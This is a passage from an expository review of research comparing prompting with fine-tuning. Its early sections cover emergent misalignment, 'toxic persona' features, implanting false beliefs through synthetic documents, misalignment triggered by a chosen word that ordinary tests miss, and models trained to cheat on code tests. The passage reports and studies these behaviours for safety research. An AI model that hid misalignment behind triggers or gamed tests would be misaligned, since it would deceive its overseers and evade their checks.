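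A more serious problem is that the prompted models never saw the insecure code, so there is little reason for their answers to depend on distance from it. The eight examples in the prompt were conversational questions with harmful answers, so a question far from the code may well have been close to the examples. The positive correlations could then reflect the rule that Li and colleagues propose for training, that behaviour spreads most to prompts that resemble the examples. Measuring distance from the examples in the prompt would test this, as would putting the insecure code in the prompt.

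### Evidence for persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for personas inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked for features that had become more active.

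From the 1,000 most promising candidates, they selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The most influential was one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the trained models' activations suppressed them. It was active in every misaligned model they examined.

These interventions show that the feature can cause misalignment, but they are weaker evidence that it represents a persona. The researchers chose the features for their effect on harmful answers and then interpreted them from the texts that activated them.

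Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for incorrect answers. The models became broadly misaligned, even though the reward was only a number and contained no malicious text to imitate. They suggest that training draws on a representation of misalignment that the model already has. Some models mentioned a "bad boy persona" or similar character in their written reasoning, and did so more often after training on incorrect answers than on correct ones.

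Persona vectors, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) in *Persona Vectors*, allow a more direct comparison with prompting. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to calculate one. A model answers the same $N$ questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one. If $h_+(q_i)$ and $h_-(q_i)$ are its average activations while answering question $q_i$ under the two prompts, the vector is

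$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_+(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_-(q_i).$$

Researchers can then measure how far a prompt or training moves the activations along $e$. Chen and colleagues found that changes in a trait after fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along that trait's vector. A direction defined entirely by prompting therefore also describes part of the effect of training.

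The two changes can share one direction and still differ. Suppose the vector points along the first of two axes, a prompt moves the activations by (3, 0), and training moves them by (3, 4). Both changes measure 3 on the persona scale, but most of the change from training is in a direction that the scale doesn't measure.

### Whether the evidence separates the two accounts

The two accounts differ most clearly on whether different harmful datasets change a model in the same way. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a "misalignment direction" from models trained on bad advice and found it nearly the same for different datasets. Li and colleagues repeated this with more varied data. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.04.

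They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A single direction for all emergent misalignment can't explain this result.

It does not contradict OpenAI's findings as directly. Wang and colleagues studied a different model, used another method to find features, and identified ten rather than one. Domingues and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues' models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations. Several personas would explain this difference better than one, but the account predicts less as it allows more personas.

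Both accounts could also be right, because they explain different things. The persona account may describe what changes inside the model, while the distance account describes which prompts bring out the change. For example, harmful training could make a persona feature more active on prompts that resemble the training data. According to Domingues and colleagues, nobody can yet test the accounts against each other, because the evidence for each comes from different data, models and training methods.

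Distance also failed to predict what happened when Li and colleagues added a random token or two to the end of a question, a case where it should work. The addition barely changes the question's meaning but could change the harm score by more than 50 points. A direction fitted to the trained models' harm scores predicted these changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Because that direction was fitted to harmful answers, its success shows that the changes follow a pattern but doesn't favour either account.

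### Beliefs given in a prompt and by training

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared how firmly models hold a false belief when it comes from a prompt or from training. For the training version, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes many documents that treat the false claim as true and the model being tested is then fine-tuned on them.

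A model can repeat a claim without relying on it, so the researchers measured what they call the depth of a belief in three ways. They tested whether the model used the claim in related problems, such as rough estimates several steps removed from it. They challenged the claim or asked the model to examine it critically. They also trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, then checked whether the activations for the implanted claim resembled those for true statements.

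Training on synthetic documents often implanted beliefs deeply enough that they behaved much like genuine knowledge, while prompting did not. Training was less successful with claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. Those beliefs often did not persist when challenged, and classifiers could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models draw inferences from facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt. However, Lampinen and colleagues used invented facts that didn't contradict what the model had learned in pretraining, while Slocum and colleagues used claims that did. A prompt can supply the premises for an inference without changing any contrary information stored in the model. The comparison between prompting and training also doesn't control for the amount of data, because many documents can support a claim in more detail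 than a short prompt can.

Trained behaviour can persist against a prompt as well. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether Qwen3 4B would accept harmful requests:

| System prompt | Original model | Model trained to accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
| Accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100% |

Each prompt changed the behaviour a great deal, but neither completely overrode the training it opposed.

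### How the training prompt limits or spreads a trait

Fine-tuning data often includes the same system prompt in every example, and its wording affects where the model later shows the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and flattering the user. They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour, which made 120 trained models. Let $B(s)$ be how often a model shows the behaviour under prompt $s$. If $s_{\text{tr}}$ is the training prompt, the narrowness of the behaviour is

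$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over other prompts}.$$

A model that mentions goblins 90% of the time under its training prompt and 30% under the others has a narrowness of 60 points.

Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while behaviour learned under some more unusual prompts stayed mostly with those prompts. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their state under the default prompt. The greater this distance, the more the learned behaviour was confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The researchers propose that a shared default persona influences answers under every prompt, so training that changes this persona affects them all.

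To test this more directly, they first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default one, using ordinary web text. They then used the playful prompt to train the behaviours:

| Earlier training of the playful prompt | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, flattery | Narrowness, cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
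| To match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| To match a "competitor" persona | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| To match an "amnesiac" persona | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |

Every behaviour spread most when the prompt was closest to the default. But distance doesn't fully explain the spread, because goblins and flattery spread slightly less from the amnesiac version, which was closer to the default, than from the competitor version.

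Asking for a trait in the training prompt can also limit how much the model learns it. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to misbehave during training and remove it afterwards. This may work because the instruction already makes the bad answer likely, so training has less to change. In the small model used earlier for the reversal curse, training steps get smaller as the target token becomes more likely, so an instruction that raised the token's probability from 0.02 to 0.6 would cut the step by more than half. The third control in the insecure-code experiment, where the user asked for flawed code, may have prevented broad misalignment in the same way.

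Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation worked well against emergent misalignment in a model with 32 billion weights, but less well in one with 7 billion. It also made the models worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. This is harmless if the behaviour is unwanted, but it is a problem if a developer needs the model to learn a specialized task that looks bad out of context. A similar method adds the evil persona vector to the activations during training instead of using an instruction. This prevented misalignment effectively in ordinary fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop a model from learning its task.

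Weaker training usually limits a trait's spread only by making the model learn it less well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of unsafe answers inside the training domain largely predicts the rate outside it. The relationship is close to a straight line once both rates are converted to positions on a normal curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{outside}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{inside}}),$$

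where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the rank of the adapters mostly moved models along the same line. Changing which layers they trained altered its slope. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, $\beta$ was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. If $\alpha$ were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 84% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers 36% of the time with the first slope and 26% with the second.

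A trait that seems to be gone may still appear in certain contexts. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples removed misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, as measured by their usual questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined this remedy and two others, mixing harmless data into the training set and inoculation prompting. Models that passed the usual tests again gave a range of extreme answers when the questions contained cues from the training context. Betley and colleagues had already deliberately trained models to be misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, so tests without that word would have missed the misalignment.

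## Training on inferences the model drew in context

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms by training the model on inferences it had drawn in context. Other researchers have used the same procedure to teach models news, encyclopedia passages and short books. It has worked much better than training on the original text alone, but it can take hundreds of times as much text.

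The procedure starts with a document $D$ in the prompt, along with an instruction such as "list the consequences of this text". The model, with its original weights $\theta_0$, writes a text

$$r \sim p_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid \text{instruction}, D),$$

and usually does this many times. The training program then removes the document and the instruction and fine-tunes the model on $r$ alone. This gives the loss a term for a conclusion that the original text only implied. (Context distillation often goes further and matches the model's output probabilities as well.)

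Suppose the document is a short news item: "Marta Quill has succeeded Ivo Brandt as director of the Larkfield Observatory."

### Paraphrases, implications and questions

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared three kinds of generated text. For the observatory, they might look like this:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The Larkfield Observatory has a new director, Marta Quill, who takes over from Ivo Brandt. |
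| Implication | Quill now sets the observatory's priorities, so projects that Brandt favoured may lose support. |
| Question and answer | Whose approval does the observatory's budget need? The director approves it, and Quill succeeded Brandt as director, so it needs Quill's. |

For the third kind, the model first writes ten questions about the news. In a separate conversation, it answers them with the news in its prompt, following instructions to reason step by step and write as if it already knew the news.

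The dataset has 75 invented but plausible news items, divided equally among mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events. Each item has five multiple-choice questions about its consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Models with at least 3 billion weights did well when the news was in the prompt, but the two smaller models did poorly. Even the larger models did poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on the news, so the gap between the methods appeared once a model was capable enough to use the news in its prompt.

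They measured how much of this gap each kind of text closed. If $a_0$ is the baseline accuracy, $a_{\text{ICL}}$ the accuracy with the news in the prompt and $a$ the accuracy after training on generated text, the share recovered is

$$\frac{a - a_0}{a_{\text{ICL}} - a_0}.$$

For example, if the baseline score were 30% and the prompted score 90%, a trained model that scored 78% would have recovered 80% of the gap. Training on questions and answers consistently worked best. In larger models, it recovered nearly the whole gap in mathematics and coding, but less in the other three domains. Training curves for the 14-billion-parameter model show that training on implications also helped considerably, while training on paraphrases helped little.

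A paraphrase states the definition of addiplication in new words, but the test requires the model to apply it. Generated questions give the model practice applying it to other numbers. They also resemble the test in form, since both ask for reasoning followed by an answer, and this may explain some of their advantage. By the end of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy had almost always fallen to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the model had stopped answering in the required format. To avoid penalizing such runs, the researchers reported the best of 11 checkpoints from each, which somewhat inflates the results for every kind of training.

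Each model was also trained on questions and answers written by models of other sizes. Good results required both the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it to be capable, although a strong model trained on a weak model's text could outperform the weak model.

### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues also tried beginning each training conversation with the news, followed by the same generated paraphrases, implications and questions. Learning almost disappeared for all three kinds of text and at every model size. They call this effect contextual shadowing.

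The two formats train different predictions. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the losses are

$$-\log p(a \mid D, q) \quad\text{with the news first, and}\quad -\log p(a \mid q) \quad\text{without it.}$$

In the first format, the news is in the prompt, so the model already assigns a high probability to the answer "Quill" and has little to learn. Lampinen and colleagues suggested a similar effect for documents that state a fact more than once. Anything the model does learn from this format applies when the news is in the prompt, which it won't be during the test.

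Park and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen with textbooks and scientific papers, which define a term and then use it. However, they tested only short conversations in which the news came immediately before the generated text. In a large training set, other documents may use the term without defining it.

Fine-tuning could also interfere with in-context learning. In most runs, accuracy with the news in the prompt dropped at some point while the model was learning the news, though longer training often restored it. The researchers could not identify the cause.

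### Checking the inferences for consistency

A model's inferences may be wrong, and training on wrong ones would teach it mistakes. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) added a check for such errors. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them.

The method starts with a seed statement, from which the model writes implications and contradictions. The model then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Next, the method searches for the most probable set of true and false labels that is consistent, meaning that if the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. The last step fine-tunes the model on the statements labelled true.

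Suppose the model itself wrote the seed "Country music began in the United Kingdom" and gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives the implication "Country music is British in origin" 0.2 and the contradiction "Country music began in the United States" 0.7. These are the best scores for each label of the seed:

$$\text{seed true: } 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.036, \qquad \text{seed false: } 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.224.$$

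The program therefore rejects the seed, although the model had given it a probability above 50%. If the seed comes from a trusted source, the program fixes it as true and discards only statements that conflict with it, such as "Brandt is still the director of the observatory".

Akyürek and colleagues tested how accurately Llama 2 7B judged claims about well-known people and things. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% with ordinary prompting to 83.5% after training on statements it had generated that passed a consistency check. Without the check, accuracy reached 77.5%.

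They also gave the model new facts and asked questions that required combining them with what it already knew. For instance, a model that learns the UK has a new prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. The most successful prompt asked the model to recall related facts before it wrote implications. With ten new facts, training on these implications gave 41.7% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 facts, it gave only 12.3%, compared with 4.1%. The model evidently failed to learn many consequences of the new facts when it had to learn them together.

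The method raised accuracy on reversals from 2.2% to 48.3% for real parents and children, but only from 3.0% to 15.7% for descriptions followed by names. The model was prompted for implications in general, not specifically for reversals, so it would often not have written the reversal it needed.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can improve by training on its own text if a related fact in the prompt helps enough to outweigh the errors in the model's seeds. Suppose that 80% of the seeds are correct, and that the model answers a question correctly 50% of the time on its own and 70% of the time after reading a correct seed. Even if every wrong seed led to a wrong answer, $0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$ of the generated answers would be right. Learning to reproduce them would raise the model's accuracy from 50% to 56%. The proof assumes unlimited generated data and training to convergence, which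 the experiments did not have.

### Connecting entities with EntiGraph

Longer documents contain more facts, and most appear only once. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Training directly on these texts made the model slightly worse at answering multiple-choice questions about them. Training on repeated rephrasings improved its accuracy only slowly.

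Their method, EntiGraph, uses two prompts. With the first, a language model lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. With the second, which includes the document and two or three of these entities, a model describes how the entities are related. The observatory item has three entities, which make three pairs and one triple. A passage about Quill and Brandt might explain that Quill led the observatory after Brandt did. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the method can produce a lot of varied text without relying on the model for new topics.

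GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens in this way, about 350 times the length of the source. After Llama trained on them for two epochs, with some general web text mixed in, its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with the amount of generated text, so each doubling added about the same number of points.

The original model reached 60.4% with retrieved passages in its prompt. Training on generated text improved the model about 80% as much as retrieval did. The trained model reached 62.6% with retrieval, so the two methods were partly complementary.

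EntiGraph rearranges the facts in the source, and Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why this helps. They assume that training only memorizes the relations that appear in the text. Suppose the source links A to B, B to C and C to D. The four entities form 12 ordered pairs, so a language model trained only on the source would memorize 3 of them, or 25%.

At each step, the generator picks an ordered pair at random. If a chain of links leads from the first entity to the second, it writes down how the first is related to every entity along the chain. Picking (A, D) therefore produces the relation between A and C as well. Two of the 12 possible picks add A–C, while only one adds A–D and one adds B–D. After $t$ steps, the expected accuracy is

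$$\frac{1}{12}\left[3 + \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{12}\right)^t\right) + 2\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^t\right)\right].$$

This gives about 42% after 10 steps, 47% after 20 and 49% after 40. It cannot exceed 50%, because the source implies only six of the relations.

A general version of the formula closely fits the measured accuracy, but its adjustable parameters make a good fit easier to achieve. The formula also doesn't account for what the generator, GPT-4, already knows. GPT-4 answered 51.3% of the questions without the texts, compared with 39.5% for Llama, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's knowledge or better reasoning rather than from rearranging the source.

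### Learning what to write with SEAL

In the methods so far, people design the prompts. SEAL, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write text that it can learn from. Each round works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative sets of implications, called self-edits.
2. For each self-edit, the program fine-tunes the model with a low-rank adapter and tests it on questions about the passage, without the passage in the prompt.
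3. The program selects the self-edit that led to the greatest improvement and trains the model to write more text like it.

The researchers ran two rounds with Qwen2.5 7B, each with 50 passages from Wikipedia and five self-edits per passage. They then tested it on new passages, one at a time or 200 together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
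| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's self-edits and made them more detailed. With one passage, SEAL's self-edits worked about as well as text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. With 200 passages, SEAL's lead was clearer, and even the implications the model wrote before reinforcement learning worked slightly better than GPT-4.1's.

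Zweiger and colleagues also used SEAL on visual puzzles, where a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to transform the examples and which settings to use for its own fine-tuning. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% with the examples only in its prompt. But they selected 19 puzzles that the model could solve with a good fine-tuning setup, so the comparison with in-context learning is unfair.

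SEAL did not prevent forgetting, and the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as it learned new ones. *MixSD* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to training on text that the model would have been unlikely to write, because learning to imitate such text requires larger changes to the weights. It proposes training on text closer to the model's own distribution. This may reduce forgetting but is unlikely to be enough by itself, since SEAL's self-edits were already in the model's own words. Yang and colleagues mixed general text into their training data, a common way to protect older abilities.

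### Results from 2026

Two papers from March 2026 suggest that the amount and variety of generated text matter more than an elaborate way of producing it.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, used seven fixed prompts that ask a model to explain key concepts, make a mind map, draw implications, write difficult questions with answers, invent case studies, write a discussion between two readers and explain the text as a teacher would. At large scale, this method matched or beat SEAL, EntiGraph and several others. The reinforcement-learning methods were more efficient with little text, but their output became repetitive as the amount grew.

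The amount of generated data had a large effect on accuracy. On SEAL's 200 passages, Tang and colleagues report 58.2% accuracy with five generated samples per passage and 70.7% with 27. They used up to 3,200 samples, about 4,000 times the length of the source. Their score with five samples is well above the 43.8% in Zweiger and colleagues' table, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

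In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same articles and short books as Yang and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens from each of four existing methods, including EntiGraph, and accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval with all four. Mixing equal amounts of generated documents and generated questions with answers raised accuracy to 67.0%, a relative gain of 2.6% over retrieval, which implies that retrieval scored about 65.3%. Focusing each document on a particular question increased the relative gain to 4.4%.

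With this recipe, training beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and dataset, and combining the two did better still. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can use new documents it was trained on about as well as documents in its prompt. But the models had only about 8 billion weights, and retrieval supplies only selected passages, which aren't always the best ones. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored 86.1% when its prompt contained the whole relevant text.

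Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as much generated text as source text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as much. With about 1.75 million source tokens, this means roughly 180 million and 1.4 billion generated tokens. They extrapolated both estimates from measurements that stopped at 88 million tokens, so the estimate for the smaller model is especially uncertain.

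### Costs, errors and future questions

Generating the text can take more computation than training on it. By the usual estimate, generation takes 2 operations per parameter for each token and training takes 6. A 70-billion-parameter model writing text for an 8-billion-parameter one therefore uses $(2\times70)/(6\times8)$, or about three times, as many operations as one epoch of training on that text. SEAL also fine-tunes and tests a model for each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, so its 500 self-edits would take about four to six hours if run one at a time.

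Training uses less compute than reading the article in the prompt only if the model answers many questions. Two epochs on EntiGraph's 455 million tokens take about $4.4\times10^{19}$ operations for Llama 3 8B. Reading a 5,000-token article in the prompt takes about $8\times10^{13}$, so the two methods would use equal compute after about 550,000 questions, not counting the compute needed to generate the training text. Storing the article's keys and values for reuse would raise that number.

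Errors can also enter the training data. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the news describes a virus that makes raw chicken safe to eat, and the model generates a question about which bacteria the virus targets. Its answer begins by stating that the news doesn't specify this, so training on it would teach the model to refer to a text that is no longer in its context. A consistency check can miss unsupported claims such as "Brandt was dismissed", which is consistent with the news about the observatory but doesn't follow from it. Tang and colleagues instruct the generator to keep strictly to the source, which should help but can't guarantee accuracy.

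It is also hard to generate text that prepares the model for questions nobody has asked yet. SEAL's reward depends on having questions for each training passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself while the passage is in its prompt, but it might then overlook the same consequences in both its questions and its self-edits. EntiGraph covers many combinations of entities without knowing the questions, but much of the text it generates will never be needed to answer one.

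Han and colleagues found that adding generated questions and answers about medical records improved what the model learned from documents about the articles and short books, though questions about those texts worked better. They suggest that question-and-answer training partly teaches a model how to recall and reason with facts, an ability that can carry over to other subjects. The explanations in the answers seem important for this, since training on answers without explanations gave poor results.

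## Training a model to answer as if the context were still there

A document or instruction in a model's prompt changes the probability the model gives to every possible next token. Context distillation trains a model to reproduce these probabilities without the context, whereas training on generated inferences uses only the tokens the model wrote. Context distillation can move much of a prompt's effect into the weights. How well the trained model can draw inferences from the prompt's content depends largely on the questions or texts used in training.

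### Two ways to measure the difference

Let $c$ be the context and $x$ a question. The teacher computes $p_T(y \mid c, x)$ and the student computes $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. They usually start with the same weights, so the only difference between them at first is the prompt. Training minimizes the average divergence between them over many questions:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D\bigl(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad D(P \Vert Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

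$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that $x$ asks who directs the Larkfield Observatory, and that only two tokens are possible, "Quill" and "Brandt". The teacher has read the news and gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1). The student has not, and gives (0.5, 0.5). The divergence depends on which distribution comes first:

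$$\text{forward: } 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37, \qquad \text{reverse: } 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

The forward divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalizes the student for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. The reverse divergence weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalizes tokens that are likely under the student but not under the teacher.

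The choice between forward and reverse divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher assigns 49% probability to each of two good answers and 2% to a bad one. One student puts 98% on a single good answer and 1% on each of the others, while another spreads its probability evenly over all three. The forward divergence is 1.58 for the first student and 0.32 for the second, so minimizing it strongly favours spreading. The reverse divergence is 0.63 for the first and 0.68 for the second, so minimizing it slightly favours the student that almost never gives the bad answer.

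### A prompt of 14 conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "context distillation" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their context was a 4,600-word prompt with 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They used the forward divergence and took the training texts from a large general corpus.

A list of the numbers from 1 to 63 illustrates how distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes more likely to write the list, but does not predict 64 as its first output. Distillation trains the student model to predict what would follow the context, so it would learn to predict 64 without the list in its prompt.

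On many of the tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, and they reduced toxic text by a similar amount. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, so these results are some evidence that distillation transfers a general way of behaving along with the specific examples. People comparing the two kinds of model preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which suggests that distillation loses a little. Its advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt also shrank considerably when Askell and colleagues gave both the distilled and fine-tuned models a short prompt afterwards.

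### Instructions, examples and arithmetic

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to contexts that help with a particular task. The teacher could have instructions or solved examples in its prompt, or could write out its reasoning before answering. The student learned to give the final answer without any of these.

| Help available to the teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
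|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for ten language tasks (ROUGE-L) | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Four solved database queries | 0.3% | 22.1% | 27.7% |
| Eight solved database queries | 0.3% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Written steps for adding numbers of up to 8 digits | 0% | 95% | 93% |

Fine-tuning directly on the solved queries gave 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight. But this baseline used only 25 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001. According to the paper's general settings, distillation used 256 updates at ten times that rate, on new questions written by a language model. The fine-tuned model may have been undertrained, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation works better with the same examples when both methods have their best settings.

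In the addition experiment, distillation raised a larger model's accuracy on direct addition from 1% to 17%. The skill also carried over to simple word problems, such as finding how many turkeys two people have together, which the model had not trained on during distillation. Its accuracy on these rose from 17% to 30%.

A student also learns its teacher's mistakes. When Snell and colleagues distilled false facts, the share of paraphrased questions on which the model preferred the new answer rose from 34% to 79%. But on related facts that should have stayed the same, its score fell from 80% to 48%. The teacher scored 58% on these because it applied the new facts too widely, even when instructed not to.

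### Inferences from the definition of a new entity

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) tests inference more directly. The context was one sentence defining an entity the model had not encountered before. A language model wrote five continuations of the definition, each up to 40 tokens long. The teacher read the definition and a continuation, while the student read only the continuation. The loss covered only the tokens after the entity's name, because the student couldn't tell which entity the text was about before that point.

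One test required simple inferences. For example, after learning that *Dracula* is a horror series, the model had to choose "scared" to complete "Dracula makes me". The table shows accuracy, with the change in accuracy on questions about other entities in brackets:

| Method | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% (−15.9) | 62.9% (−8.8) |
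| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations from GPT-3.5 | 66.5% (−5.3) | 59.4% (+0.9) |
| Distillation with the model's own continuations | 61.8% (−1.6) | 58.2% (−1.5) |
| Distillation with continuations from GPT-3.5 | 65.9% (−1.6) | 65.3% (−4.2) |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% (0) | 64.1% (0) |

Distillation was not clearly better than fine-tuning at these inferences, but it usually harmed answers about other entities less. The continuations from GPT-3.5 may also have added information that doesn't follow from the definition, which would explain how distillation could outperform the prompt.

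The second test measured perplexity on real Wikipedia sentences about things that originated in 2022. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Llama 2 7B started at 8.6. Fine-tuning on the definition raised this to 9.0, distillation lowered it to 7.8, and putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 7.2. Distillation achieved a little over half of the prompt's improvement in Llama 2 7B and about 63% of it in GPT-Neo.

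Much of this information comes from the teacher's probabilities rather than the text of the continuations. If a definition mentions Bangladesh, for instance, the teacher gives "Dhaka" a higher probability, and distillation trains the student to do the same, although the definition never mentions the city. Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the continuations for GPT-Neo with ones about other entities, adding only the right name at the front. Perplexity still fell from 31.0 to 26.7, compared with 25.3 for the right continuations. With the right continuations but the wrong definition, it rose from 31.0 to 33.6.

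These sentences came from Wikipedia rather than the generator, so the results are fairly good evidence that distillation transfers more than the trained wording. The remaining gap shows that five continuations do not convey everything the model can infer when the definition is in its context.

### Learning from the student's own mistakes

Methods that train on fixed text or on text written by the teacher are called off-policy. During training, the student predicts each token after a good partial answer, but at test time it has to continue its own partial answer, which may contain a mistake. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it matters more as answers get longer. If the student has a 2% chance at each token of departing from anything the teacher would write, its chance of getting through 100 tokens without doing so is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. After a departure, it is in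 a situation that its training did not cover.

On-policy distillation corrects it by training on text the student writes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, repeat these steps:

1. The student reads the question without the context and writes an answer $y$.
2. The teacher reads the context, the question and the student's answer, and computes its probabilities for the next token at every position.
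3. The training program changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at those positions.

The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Vert\,p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\bigr)\right].$$

This is the reverse divergence, which Ye and colleagues approximate using the student's 256 most likely tokens at each position. If the student begins "The director is", the teacher's probabilities push it towards "Marta Quill". If the student has written "Ivo Brandt", those probabilities can push it towards a correction, which text written by the teacher might never contain.

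### Lessons from solved problems

In their first application, Ye and colleagues had a model solve problems and write down general lessons, without access to the correct answers. One such lesson is that remainders often repeat in a cycle, which can shorten a calculation. The combined lessons from up to 30 problems became the context. In the second application, the context was a system prompt that had been optimized for medical questions or for detecting harmful content. These are some of the results:

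| Task and student | No context | Context in prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3 1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3 4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Harmful content, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

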